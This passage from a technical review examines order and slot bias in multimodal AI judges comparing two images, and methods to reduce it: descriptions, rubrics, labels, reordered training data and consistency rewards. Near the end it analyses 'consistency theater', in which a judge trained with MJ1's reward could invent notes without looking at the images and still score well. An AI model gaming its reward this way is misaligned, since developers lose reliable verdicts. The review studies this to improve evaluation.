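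The argument supports MJ1's first stage better than its third, which comes after attention to the images has fallen. It also suggests a new way that order could matter, which Kumar and colleagues didn't test. The template asks for A's description before B's, so describing the red car could take up most of the period of high attention and leave the blue car with a less careful description.

### When the description contains the error

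The main objection to written descriptions is that a judge can write down its mistake and then rely on it, as with the misplaced wheel. Models do this in other settings too. *MM-Snowball* (2026) inserted false statements into conversations about images. Most models became less accurate as the conversation continued, and nearly all recovered when the last turn directed them back to the image. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, models almost never used the image to correct a relation they had already written down.

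*MLLM-as-a-Judge*, an early test of models as judges, also gave little support for longer reasoning. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V and Gemini reason in three steps when judging written answers. The models invented fewer details, but they agreed with people no more often, and less often on many datasets.

A judge can see an image correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated this error from misperception. They asked judges to compare a correct written answer with a copy that contained a false visual detail, and also asked about that detail directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong answer on 30.5% of pairs. It also got the direct question wrong on 14.0% of all pairs, but on 16.4% it got the direct question right and still chose the wrong answer. The researchers trained their own judge,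 Perception-Judge, on altered answers of this kind, and its total error was 14.3%.

A description could fix errors of the second kind, if the judge acts on it. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) tested this with 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph have the same colour or material. Eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters described each thing in a separate request, and a fixed rule compared the two descriptions. The rule's answer differed from the model's direct answer in 1,396 cases. The rule was right in about 1,113 of these and the direct answer in 283, so using descriptions corrected about four times as many errors as it introduced.

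The descriptions helped more when the image was removed. For seven of the models, on questions where they described both things, direct answers were right 73.2% of the time. Adding the descriptions to the prompt raised accuracy to about 80% with the image kept and to 88.1% with it removed. When the descriptions contradicted a model's direct answer, the model followed the descriptions 78.7% of the time with the image present and 99.7% of the time without it.

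Giving the model a better view helped much less. When the researchers cropped and enlarged the two things and placed them side by side, accuracy on direct questions rose by only 1.1 points. This set-up is the most similar to a joined picture of two candidates.

For the two cars, the equivalent procedure would be to describe each picture in its own request and then compare the descriptions without the pictures. The judge couldn't mix up the two cars while describing them, just as it couldn't when scoring each image alone. MJ1 instead writes both descriptions in one answer and scores the candidates with both images still available.

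Wu and Latecki's full method also keeps the direct answer and averages its probabilities with those from the descriptions. In the running example, the direct probability for the blue car is 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. If the descriptions give it 0.90, the averages are 0.86 and 0.64, so it wins in both orders. But if the judge wrongly describes the blue car as damaged and the descriptions give it 0.10, the averages are 0.46 and 0.24, and the red car wins in both orders.

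Results on colours may not carry over to judging quality. In Wu and Latecki's tests, the property to describe was known in advance and took only a word or two. A judge describing the red car image by itself might mention the sea, the paint and the light, but not the wheel. Some differences are also hard to put into words, and FOCUS found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on questions about several images when it had to combine written answers about each one. The judge could also favour one slot when it compares the descriptions, as many judges of written text do.

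The content of the description also matters when a model judges text answers about an image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* proposes BIRCH, in which the judge corrects both candidate answers against the image, merges them into a reference and compares each answer with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 66.5% to 75.8%, while a general caption of the image lowered it to 65.8%. The reference covers the details on which the answers disagree, which a caption may leave out. But the reference sometimes kept a false claim, and the judge sometimes chose the wrong answer even when the reference was correct.

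### Criteria written before the comparison

A judge can start from explicit criteria instead of describing the images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* builds these criteria from about 100 pairs of images with known preferences. For each pair, a model explains why people preferred one image by writing criteria that a judge can check on a single image. A second request tests whether the criteria lead to the right choice, and if they don't, the model revises them up to five times. Another model merges the criteria that pass into one rubric, which the judge receives with every new pair.

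In a second version, the model that writes the rubric also sees examples selected by people, each showing two images, which one was preferred, and why. The researchers tested both versions with the images in the benchmark's original order and reversed. This is one of the few studies of such methods to measure the effect of order before and after. The last column is the error rate in the reversed order divided by the error rate in the original order, calculated from the accuracies.

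| Judge | Rubric | Right, original order | Right, reversed order | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 | 3.2 |
| | Without examples | 86.0% | 54.4% | 31.6 | 3.3 |
| | With examples | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | None | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 | 3.9 |
| | Without examples | 90.2% | 62.0% | 28.2 | 3.9 |
| | With examples | 93.4% | 84.1% | 9.3 | 2.4 |
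| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 | 4.6 |
| | Without examples | 92.2% | 64.4% | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| | With examples | 95.2% | 86.3% | 8.9 | 2.9 |

Gaps this large suggest that the benchmark, HPDv3, usually lists the preferred image in the same slot. They also mean that GPT-5 without a rubric changed its choice on at least 32.6% of pairs, more than twice the share for the newer GPT-5.5 in Huang and colleagues' test of edited pictures, which allowed ties.

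The rubric without examples made the judges more accurate but hardly less dependent on order. The gap shrank by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, and errors fell by similar proportions in both orders. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy averaged over the two orders rose from 67.2% to 70.2%, which a developer who saw only that figure might mistake for a reduction in slot preference.

With examples, the gap fell by more than 20 points for every judge, and the ratio of errors fell too. It's unclear whether slot preference itself weakened, because in the additive model the gap shrinks if b falls, but also if b stays the same and the judge's preference for the better image, m, grows. The examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy to 85.0%, so m probably grew. Log-odds from both orders could separate the two effects, but the researchers report only accuracies.

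An average of 85.0% is also surprisingly high, given that HPSv3, a model trained specifically to predict human preferences between images, scored 76.9% on the same benchmark. The examples came from the benchmark's training data, so they may have helped the judge match the preferences of the benchmark's annotators. A developer with different images and users might gain less.

Once the rubric exists, the judge needs only one request per comparison, so a developer can combine the rubric with order reversal to deal with the remaining gap. A criterion such as "all wheels are round" would direct the judge to the detail that separates the two cars. The judge would still have to record which car has the warped wheel, and the researchers didn't count how often judges got that wrong.

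## Do labels, markers or a different layout keep the two images apart?

A judge that finds a warped wheel has to attribute it to the correct car, and "the car on the left" is an unreliable reference if the model confuses left and right. A developer can instead put a number beside each image, draw a letter or box on it, or supply two separate images rather than one joined picture. These aids help with some tasks, but most of the evidence comes from questions about a single image. Tests on judges show that a label can also bias the judge's choice.

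### Separate images or one joined picture

Two studies compared joined images with separate ones, though they tested question answering rather than judging. *Benchmarking Multi-Image Understanding in Vision and Language Models* (2024) joined images in a row of two or a grid of four, with red lines between them. Most models did worse than with separate images, but the LLaVA models did better, which the study attributes to their training on one image at a time. *VipAct* (2024) joined images with margins between them and found that both GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision-7B became less accurate, though the drop was more consistent for GPT-4o.

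Joining images can also shrink each one, so some of the loss may come from missing detail and not from mixing up the images. Either way, separate images are the better default for a model whose training included them. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) still joined images, placing two side by side when asking models to rate their similarity and three when asking which side was the odd one out.

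Separate images spare the judge from having to say "left" or "right", but the judge can still favour one slot.

### Numbers and names in the text

*Towards Open-ended Visual Quality Comparison* (2024) trained a model to compare image quality and put a short text before each image, such as "The first image:", because a model might otherwise confuse information from different images. Such labels don't remove slot preference, since the judges that Chang and colleagues tested on MJ-Bench had similar labels and still showed it.

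A judge can also be biased toward the label itself. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues tested two judges on sets of three images numbered 1, 2 and 3, then reversed the numbers without moving the images. A judge with no bias toward a position or number would pick each image about 33% of the time.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Last image wins, numbered 1, 2, 3 | 45% | 46% |
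| Last image wins, numbered 3, 2, 1 | 19% | 24% |
| First image wins, numbered 3, 2, 1 | 66% | 64% |

The model mostly preferred whichever image was numbered 3. It chose that image more often when the image came first, so position probably mattered too. Replacing letters with arbitrary codes did not remove the preference of Seo's 4B judge, but that was a different model, and numbers have an order that such codes lack.

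These results show that the same judge can favour the first of two images but the last of three. With eight images, Qwen3-VL-8B picked one of the last two 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A correction based on pairs could therefore worsen the bias in larger sets.

A text label works only if the model can connect it to the right image, which it does partly through position codes. Chang and colleagues gave all the images the same position codes, in requests where the images couldn't attend to each other. The last image's share of wins rose from 83% to 92% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 80% to 98% for Qwen3-VL-32B. They conclude that shared codes break the link between a number and its image. The shared codes that worked in Cheng and colleagues' tests may therefore not suit a judge that has to name an image by number.

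Keeping the images completely apart inside the model also makes comparisons less accurate. When Chang and colleagues blocked attention between three images, both judges' agreement with people's choice of the best one fell by about 15 points. Replacing the other images with noise, as FOCUS does at its strongest setting, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement by 25.6 points. Strengthening the delimiter tokens lowered agreement much less, but it left the judge almost as sensitive as before to the addition of a worse image.

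### Marking the two objects in a question

Marks drawn on the image can show the model where to look. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, tested this on questions about how two objects in one photograph relate to each other, such as whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to locate the cup and the plate and return a box for each. It doesn't see the possible answers at this stage.
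2. Crop the picture to the area around both boxes, with a margin. Draw a red box marked S around the cup, the subject of the question, and a blue box marked O around the plate, the object.
3. Ask the question about the original picture and about the marked crop, and keep the answer with the larger lead over its nearest alternative. For some relations, including left and right, use the box coordinates instead if they give a clear answer.
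4. If the two pictures give different answers and the coordinates haven't settled the question, exchange the cup and the plate and ask again. "Left" should become "right". If only one of the pictures passes this check, use its original answer.

On 900 questions that the researchers had set aside before scoring any model, this raised the average accuracy of two Qwen3-VL-8B models from 72.9% to 76.9%. It takes about seven times as long as a direct answer. On an earlier set of questions, using seven different prompts about the original picture took a similar amount of computation but barely raised accuracy.

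They also tested the marks separately, using the same two models and 1,800 questions.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 70.3% |
| Crop without marks | 71.5% |
| Crop with marks, using the model's own boxes | 73.2% |
| Crop with marks, using the correct boxes | 79.3% |
| Crop with the model's own boxes, S and O exchanged | 71.5% |
| Crop with marks moved to random places | 70.7% |

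The model's own marks raised accuracy with the crop by 1.64 points, and correct boxes raised it by a further 6.17. Swapping S and O lowered accuracy by 1.67 points, which cancelled the benefit of the marks, so a mark has to be on the right object to help.

The loss from exchanging the roles is also surprisingly small, since the exchange would have reversed most of the models' answers about direction if they had relied on the letters alone. They could still find the cup and the plate because the question named them. A judge comparing two images of "a car parked by the sea" can't tell them apart by name, so a misplaced label could do more harm. But a developer who joins two candidate images knows where each one is and can draw correct boxes without asking the model.

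It's unclear whether adding letters to the boxes improves accuracy. On the 900 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 76.7% with plain red and blue boxes and 76.1% with lettered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, seven models chose between two captions for a picture. They averaged 73.1% with the original picture, 77.7% with boxes and 80.8% with lettered boxes.

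When a model places its own marks, its left-right bias can also affect where it puts them. On the 900 questions, when the correct answer was "left of", the full method raised accuracy from 58% to 72% for one model and from 60% to 80% for the other. When the answer was "right of", accuracy fell from 81% to 75% and from 69% to 62%. The order in which the request named the objects may partly explain this. On 400 questions with equal numbers of left and right answers, the boxes put the subject on the left 60.9% of the time when the request named it first, and 34.3% when it named the other object first.

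Liu and colleagues tested Set-of-Mark, an existing method that numbers the regions of an image, on two models and two datasets. It lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.9 points.

### Numbers, shading and grid lines

Different marks help with different tasks. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 200 scenes for each of five tasks and added numbers, grey shading or grid lines without changing the shapes or the correct answers. Each scene was a single image. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-38B.

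| Task | Added mark | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shapes of one kind | A number above each shape | +6.0 to +17.5 |
| | Grey shading | +1.7 on average |
| | Grid lines | −4.1 on average |
| Ranking clocks by time | Numbers on the dials | +8.5 to +25.0 |
| Ranking shapes by size | Grey shading | +4.0 to +11.0 |
| | Grid lines | +2.0 to +8.0 |
| Predicting how a shape will look after being moved or turned | Grid lines | +2.0 to +5.5 |

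The fifth task was ranking angles, where shading raised the share of pairs in the right order by 0.4 to 8.8 points.

Only the counting task tests whether giving each item its own label helps. The clocks, angles and shapes in the ranking tasks already had identifying numbers in every version, and the numbers on a clock's dial help the model read the time rather than distinguish one clock from another.

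In the counting task, the main difficulty was keeping track of the shapes, not seeing them. Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of the unmarked scenes and recognised single shapes 95.9% of the time, but it was right only 72.0% of the time when asked to count one kind. GPT-5.4 mini used vague descriptions such as "the upper-left one", or no clear reference, in 84.5% of its answers about unmarked scenes. When the shapes were numbered, it used the numbers in 86.0% of its answers.

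The scenes contained 19 shapes on average, so names may help less with only two images. They could still help when a judge lists many details of both images and has to record which image each detail belongs to. In six Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, numbering improved counting by 9.0 to 23.5 points, and the gain did not shrink steadily with model size.

Shading also reduced an error somewhat like a left-right swap, in which a model measures an angle on the wrong side of its two lines. The share of such errors fell from 18.4% to 8.5% for Gemini and from 23.9% to 13.1% for InternVL. It fell only from 31.6% to 27.9% for Qwen3-VL and didn't fall for GPT-5.4 mini.

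Stating information in words can also help. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *VERIWORLD* that models often did much better on interactive 3D tasks when the request stated details, such as which object was which, than when the models had to work them out from the scene.

### Drawing labels on two candidates

Marks on a candidate change the picture the judge has to assess. A judge looking for visual faults might treat a letter on the car's door as a fault. Huang and colleagues included a small sticker among the irrelevant changes they tested for bias. The marks should therefore have the same size, colour and position on both candidates. SEER's red and blue boxes would break this rule, because the judge might prefer one colour. Even identical marks can cover empty sky in one picture and the faulty wheel in the other, so it's safer to put them in a margin outside each picture.

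The labels still have to differ, and a judge may prefer A to B. Asking in both orders cancels that preference only if each letter stays with its position instead of moving with its car. Suppose the judge's preference for the blue car adds 0.5 to its log-odds, coming first adds 0.2 for either car, and being labelled A instead of B adds 0.8. The log-odds for the blue car are then as follows:

| Labelling | Blue car first | Blue car second | Sum |
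|---|---|---|---|
| The first car is always A | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 1.0 |
| The red car is always A | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.5 | −0.6 |

The blue car wins by the same margin as before when the letters are fixed to the slots. If the letter A is instead drawn permanently on the red car, the red car wins in both orders, so the judge appears consistent. A developer should therefore add the letters after arranging the images and redraw them when the images change places.

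## Can a judge be trained to ignore the order?

Training can make a judge much less dependent on order, though it hasn't eliminated the dependence in the studies so far. During training, developers show the model each comparison in several orders, or reward it for picking the same image after the images change position. The trained judge then needs only one request per comparison.

Training could also correct a judge that attributes the red car's warped wheel to the blue car in both orders. Asking in both orders can't reveal that error because the two answers agree. But if the training data are labeled with the correct winner, both answers are marked wrong and training makes both less likely.

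### Reversed copies of each pair

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model sees a pair and its right answer, and training reduces a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. In the additive model, the probability is σ(m + b) when the better image comes first, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns log-odds into a probability. If the better image always comes first in the training data, raising the slot preference b reduces the loss exactly as much as raising m, so the model may simply learn to favour the slot. With a reversed copy of every pair, the combined loss is

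loss = −ln σ(m + b) − ln σ(m − b).

For any fixed m, this loss is lowest when b = 0. For the two cars, where m = 0.5, the loss is 1.18 when b = 1.0 and 0.95 when b = 0.

Some training sets put the preferred image in one slot more often than the other. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of edited pictures on 30,695 pairs, and the preferred edit was in slot A in 55.7% of them. Adding a copy of each pair in reverse order would remove this small incentive to choose A.

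*VisionQ* measures how much training on reordered copies of each question helps. Its judges see two to four outputs of computer vision methods joined into one picture, each under a letter, and pick the best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The right answer is the output that the original paper's authors claimed was best. The researchers trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, with direct preference optimisation. The preferred and rejected responses contained the same sentence of evidence and differed only in the letter, so training did not reward length. The training data included every rotation of each question's options, so the right answer appeared in each position equally often.

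The table shows results on 538 questions from papers not in the training data. The right answer was last in 38.8% of the questions.

| Orders in the training data | Accuracy | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| Original order only | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Original order and one other | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Every rotation | 61.0% | 43.9% |

Training on examples in their original order hardly changed the preference for the last option, and most of the improvement came with the reordered copies. Those copies also gave the model more training examples, which may explain part of the gain. Even the fully trained judge, VisionQ-Judge, chose the last option too often. It picked the same output in every order on about half the questions, compared with 26.8% for the base model.

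Averaging the base model's log-probabilities over all rotations raised accuracy by about as much as training did, but it took 2.8 requests per question. PriDe, which subtracts a fixed preference for each letter, added only 0.9 points. Doing both training and averaging gave the best result, 61.2%, on hardware where the trained judge scored 57.4% with one request. (Changing only the type of GPU changed the base model's answer on 117 of the 538 questions, so a test of order dependence should run both orders on the same type.)

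A judge that needs only one request per comparison would be most useful for training image generators, because that training takes so many comparisons. Chang and colleagues did 16 training runs with rewards from a judge that saw each pair of images in only one order. Across the 716,800 comparisons in those runs, the image shown first won 62.5% of the time.

### What the training changed in VisionQ-Judge

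To test whether a judge favors a slot or an output, the researchers moved every output by one place and left the letters where they were. A judge that responds to content should choose the same output again.

| | Gemma-4-E4B | VisionQ-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the output | 36.8% | 58.2% |
| Answer stays in the same slot | 53.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer moves to another output | 9.7% | 14.3% |

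Removing the letters and naming the options by position gave nearly the same results, so the remaining preference is mainly for a place in the picture.

In a second test, attention knockout, the researchers examined how information from the picture reaches the answer. They stopped the position where the model writes its answer from attending to the image tokens, in nine consecutive layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the answer by at most 15.6% for VisionQ-Judge and at most 1.8% for the base model. These are relative changes, so a fall of 15.6% would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.51.

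The base model did use the picture. When the researchers instead stopped the list of options from attending to the picture, the probability fell by 21.5% for the base model and 12.9% for VisionQ-Judge. Training therefore seems to have made the answer depend more directly on the images. The knockout results for VisionQ-Judge come from a single training run, and all the models in these tests belong to the Gemma family.

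Neither model made much use of the criterion in the question. VisionQ-Judge was right 58.9% of the time when the question named the correct criterion and 60.2% when it asked only which output was better overall. Naming a different criterion changed 16 to 21% of its answers, while rewording the original criterion changed 9.7%.

The training data may explain this. The winner is almost always the paper's own method, so a judge can do well by choosing whichever output looks best overall. If a developer asked such a judge which car has the better wheels, it might pick the nicer picture instead. The researchers propose, but have not built, a test in which two criteria favour different outputs of the same comparison. Placing the criterion before the picture may help a little. In that order, VisionQ-Judge did 5.2 points better with the right criterion than with a wrong one, compared with 1.1 points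 in the usual order.

### Changing the order during reinforcement learning

*PeRL* (2025) reorders images within group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to one question, gives each a reward, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The method, applied to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, works as follows:

1. Take a question about several images and make a copy with the images in a random order.
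2. Correct the answer if necessary. If the options are images, for example, the right letter moves with its image. GPT-4o decides beforehand whether a new order changes the answer.
3. Sample six answers to the original and six to the copy, and reward each for being right and for having the required format.
4. Compute each answer's advantage from all twelve rewards together: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.
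5. Update the model, making answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Putting both orders in one group matters when a judge always picks the first slot, because its answers are all right with the blue car first and all wrong with the red car first. If a group had only one order, its rewards would be identical, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. In the combined group, ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so training discourages picking the first slot when the red car is there.

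*PeRL* gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without additional training, had to say which of two forest photographs was more like a third. It correctly chose the first, noting that it had less mist than the reference and that the other had none. When the photographs were swapped, the model again chose the first, which was now wrong. It also changed its descriptions, writing that the photograph now in first place had diffused light, possibly from mist, and that the other lacked the misty atmosphere.

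The researchers kept the number of answers at twelve per question and varied the number of orders. The benchmarks consist of general questions about several images.

| Orders per question | Mantis-Eval | BLINK | MMIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.80% | 55.23% | 52.00% |
| 1 | 75.93% | 56.91% | 52.26% |
| 2 | 76.39% | 58.53% | 54.23% |
| 3 | 77.78% | 59.50% | 54.55% |
| 4 | 74.07% | 57.02% | 52.17% |

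On Mantis-Eval, reinforcement learning without reordering produced most of the gain, and adding a second order yielded about one more correct answer. The evidence for reordering is stronger on MMIU, which has 11,698 questions, because almost all of the improvement there came with the second order. Four orders were no better than one on MMIU, perhaps because each order then had only three sampled answers. These results are accuracies, so they don't show how often the trained model still changes its answer when the images are reordered.

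### A reward for consistent verdicts

Kumar and colleagues reward consistency directly in MJ1. They adapted the idea from J1, a judge of text answers that earned a reward for reaching the right verdict in both orders. MJ1 first learns to imitate example judgements that describe the images before scoring them. It then trains with GRPO on the reward

R = R_format + R_correct + R_consistency.

The format part is worth up to 0.2 and depends on how many of the 11 required sections and sub-sections have the right markup. The correctness part is 1 if the better candidate gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. The consistency part is also 1 or 0. An answer without readable scores earns nothing.

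The consistency part of the reward uses the same check the researchers ran on the untrained judge. They swap the candidates, relabel the judge's notes to match, and have it write only the evaluation and scores again. Suppose the red car is A, the blue car is B, and the judge gives A a 5 and B an 8. After the swap, the blue car is A, so the judge earns this reward only if it now gives A the higher score.

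The next table applies the formula to four kinds of behaviour, all with correct formatting.

| Behaviour with the red car as A | Correctness | Consistency | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct notes, verdict follows them | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Correct notes, always picks B | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Correct notes, always picks A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Warped wheel recorded under the blue car, verdict follows the notes | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

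A consistent mistake therefore earns as much as a correct verdict that depends on image order. A judge could invent its notes without looking at the images and then follow them. If it guessed correctly half the time, it would average 1.7, while an always consistent judge that was right 77% of the time would average 1.97. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call "consistency theater", and do not rule it out. They argue that it is difficult because the judge has to commit to its observations before it writes anything else. The correctness reward also discourages it, since GRPO compares answers to the same pair with one another. Once those answers are all consistent and well formatted, their rewards differ only in correctness.

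The larger gap in the check is that it reuses the original descriptions after the images are swapped. In the forest example, the model associated mist with whichever photograph came first. A judge that followed the original descriptions would pass the check, even though describing the swapped photographs again would produce different descriptions and a different winner. Passing shows that the final stages follow the descriptions, but not that the judge would describe the swapped images correctly.

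Before the consistency reward, the model chose the image in slot A 67% of the time, about twice as often as the one in slot B. With the reward, it chose the two slots about equally often. If the original order was random, swapping the images in every pair would have changed the original model's choice of winner in at least a third of them. The near-equal split with the reward doesn't show that such changes became rare.

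### Results on Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks and reports human accuracy above 90%. In March 2026, MJ1 averaged 77.0%, while the untrained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 58.5%.

| Task | Before training | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 60.0% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Edited images | 59.5% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
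| Conversations that mix text and images | 57.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Multimodal reasoning | 57.3% | 76.4% | 79.5% |

MJ1 scored 0.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro overall, but that lead is too small to be clear from 4,000 pairs. Its lead on generated images, the task closest to the two cars, is more convincing. MJ1 did worst on mixed conversations, possibly because its training data contained none.

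The consistency reward may not account for all of the 18.5-point improvement, because the training also included imitation and a reward for correct verdicts, and Kumar and colleagues don't report accuracy without the consistency reward. In the *RubricRM* experiments, imitating written judgements produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added less than two points on this benchmark.

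Newer studies cover the two image tasks. The Gemini 3.1 Pro scores below come from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, and all the others except MJ1's come from Kan and colleagues.

| Judge | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a written rubric | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 75.4% |
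| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% |

Differences of a few points between studies mean little, because the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training, scored from 57.6% to 61.2% on generated images in these three papers. The comparison also includes no model from the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 series.

A developer can avoid slot preference by training a model to score each candidate alone, but this has reduced accuracy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a small scorer of this kind averaged 59.9% on the four tasks, compared with 64.6% when the underlying model judged the candidates itself. *VIEScore2* (2026), a model trained to score single images, gave both candidates the same score on 415 of the 1,000 pairs of generated images and 494 of the 1,000 pairs of edits.
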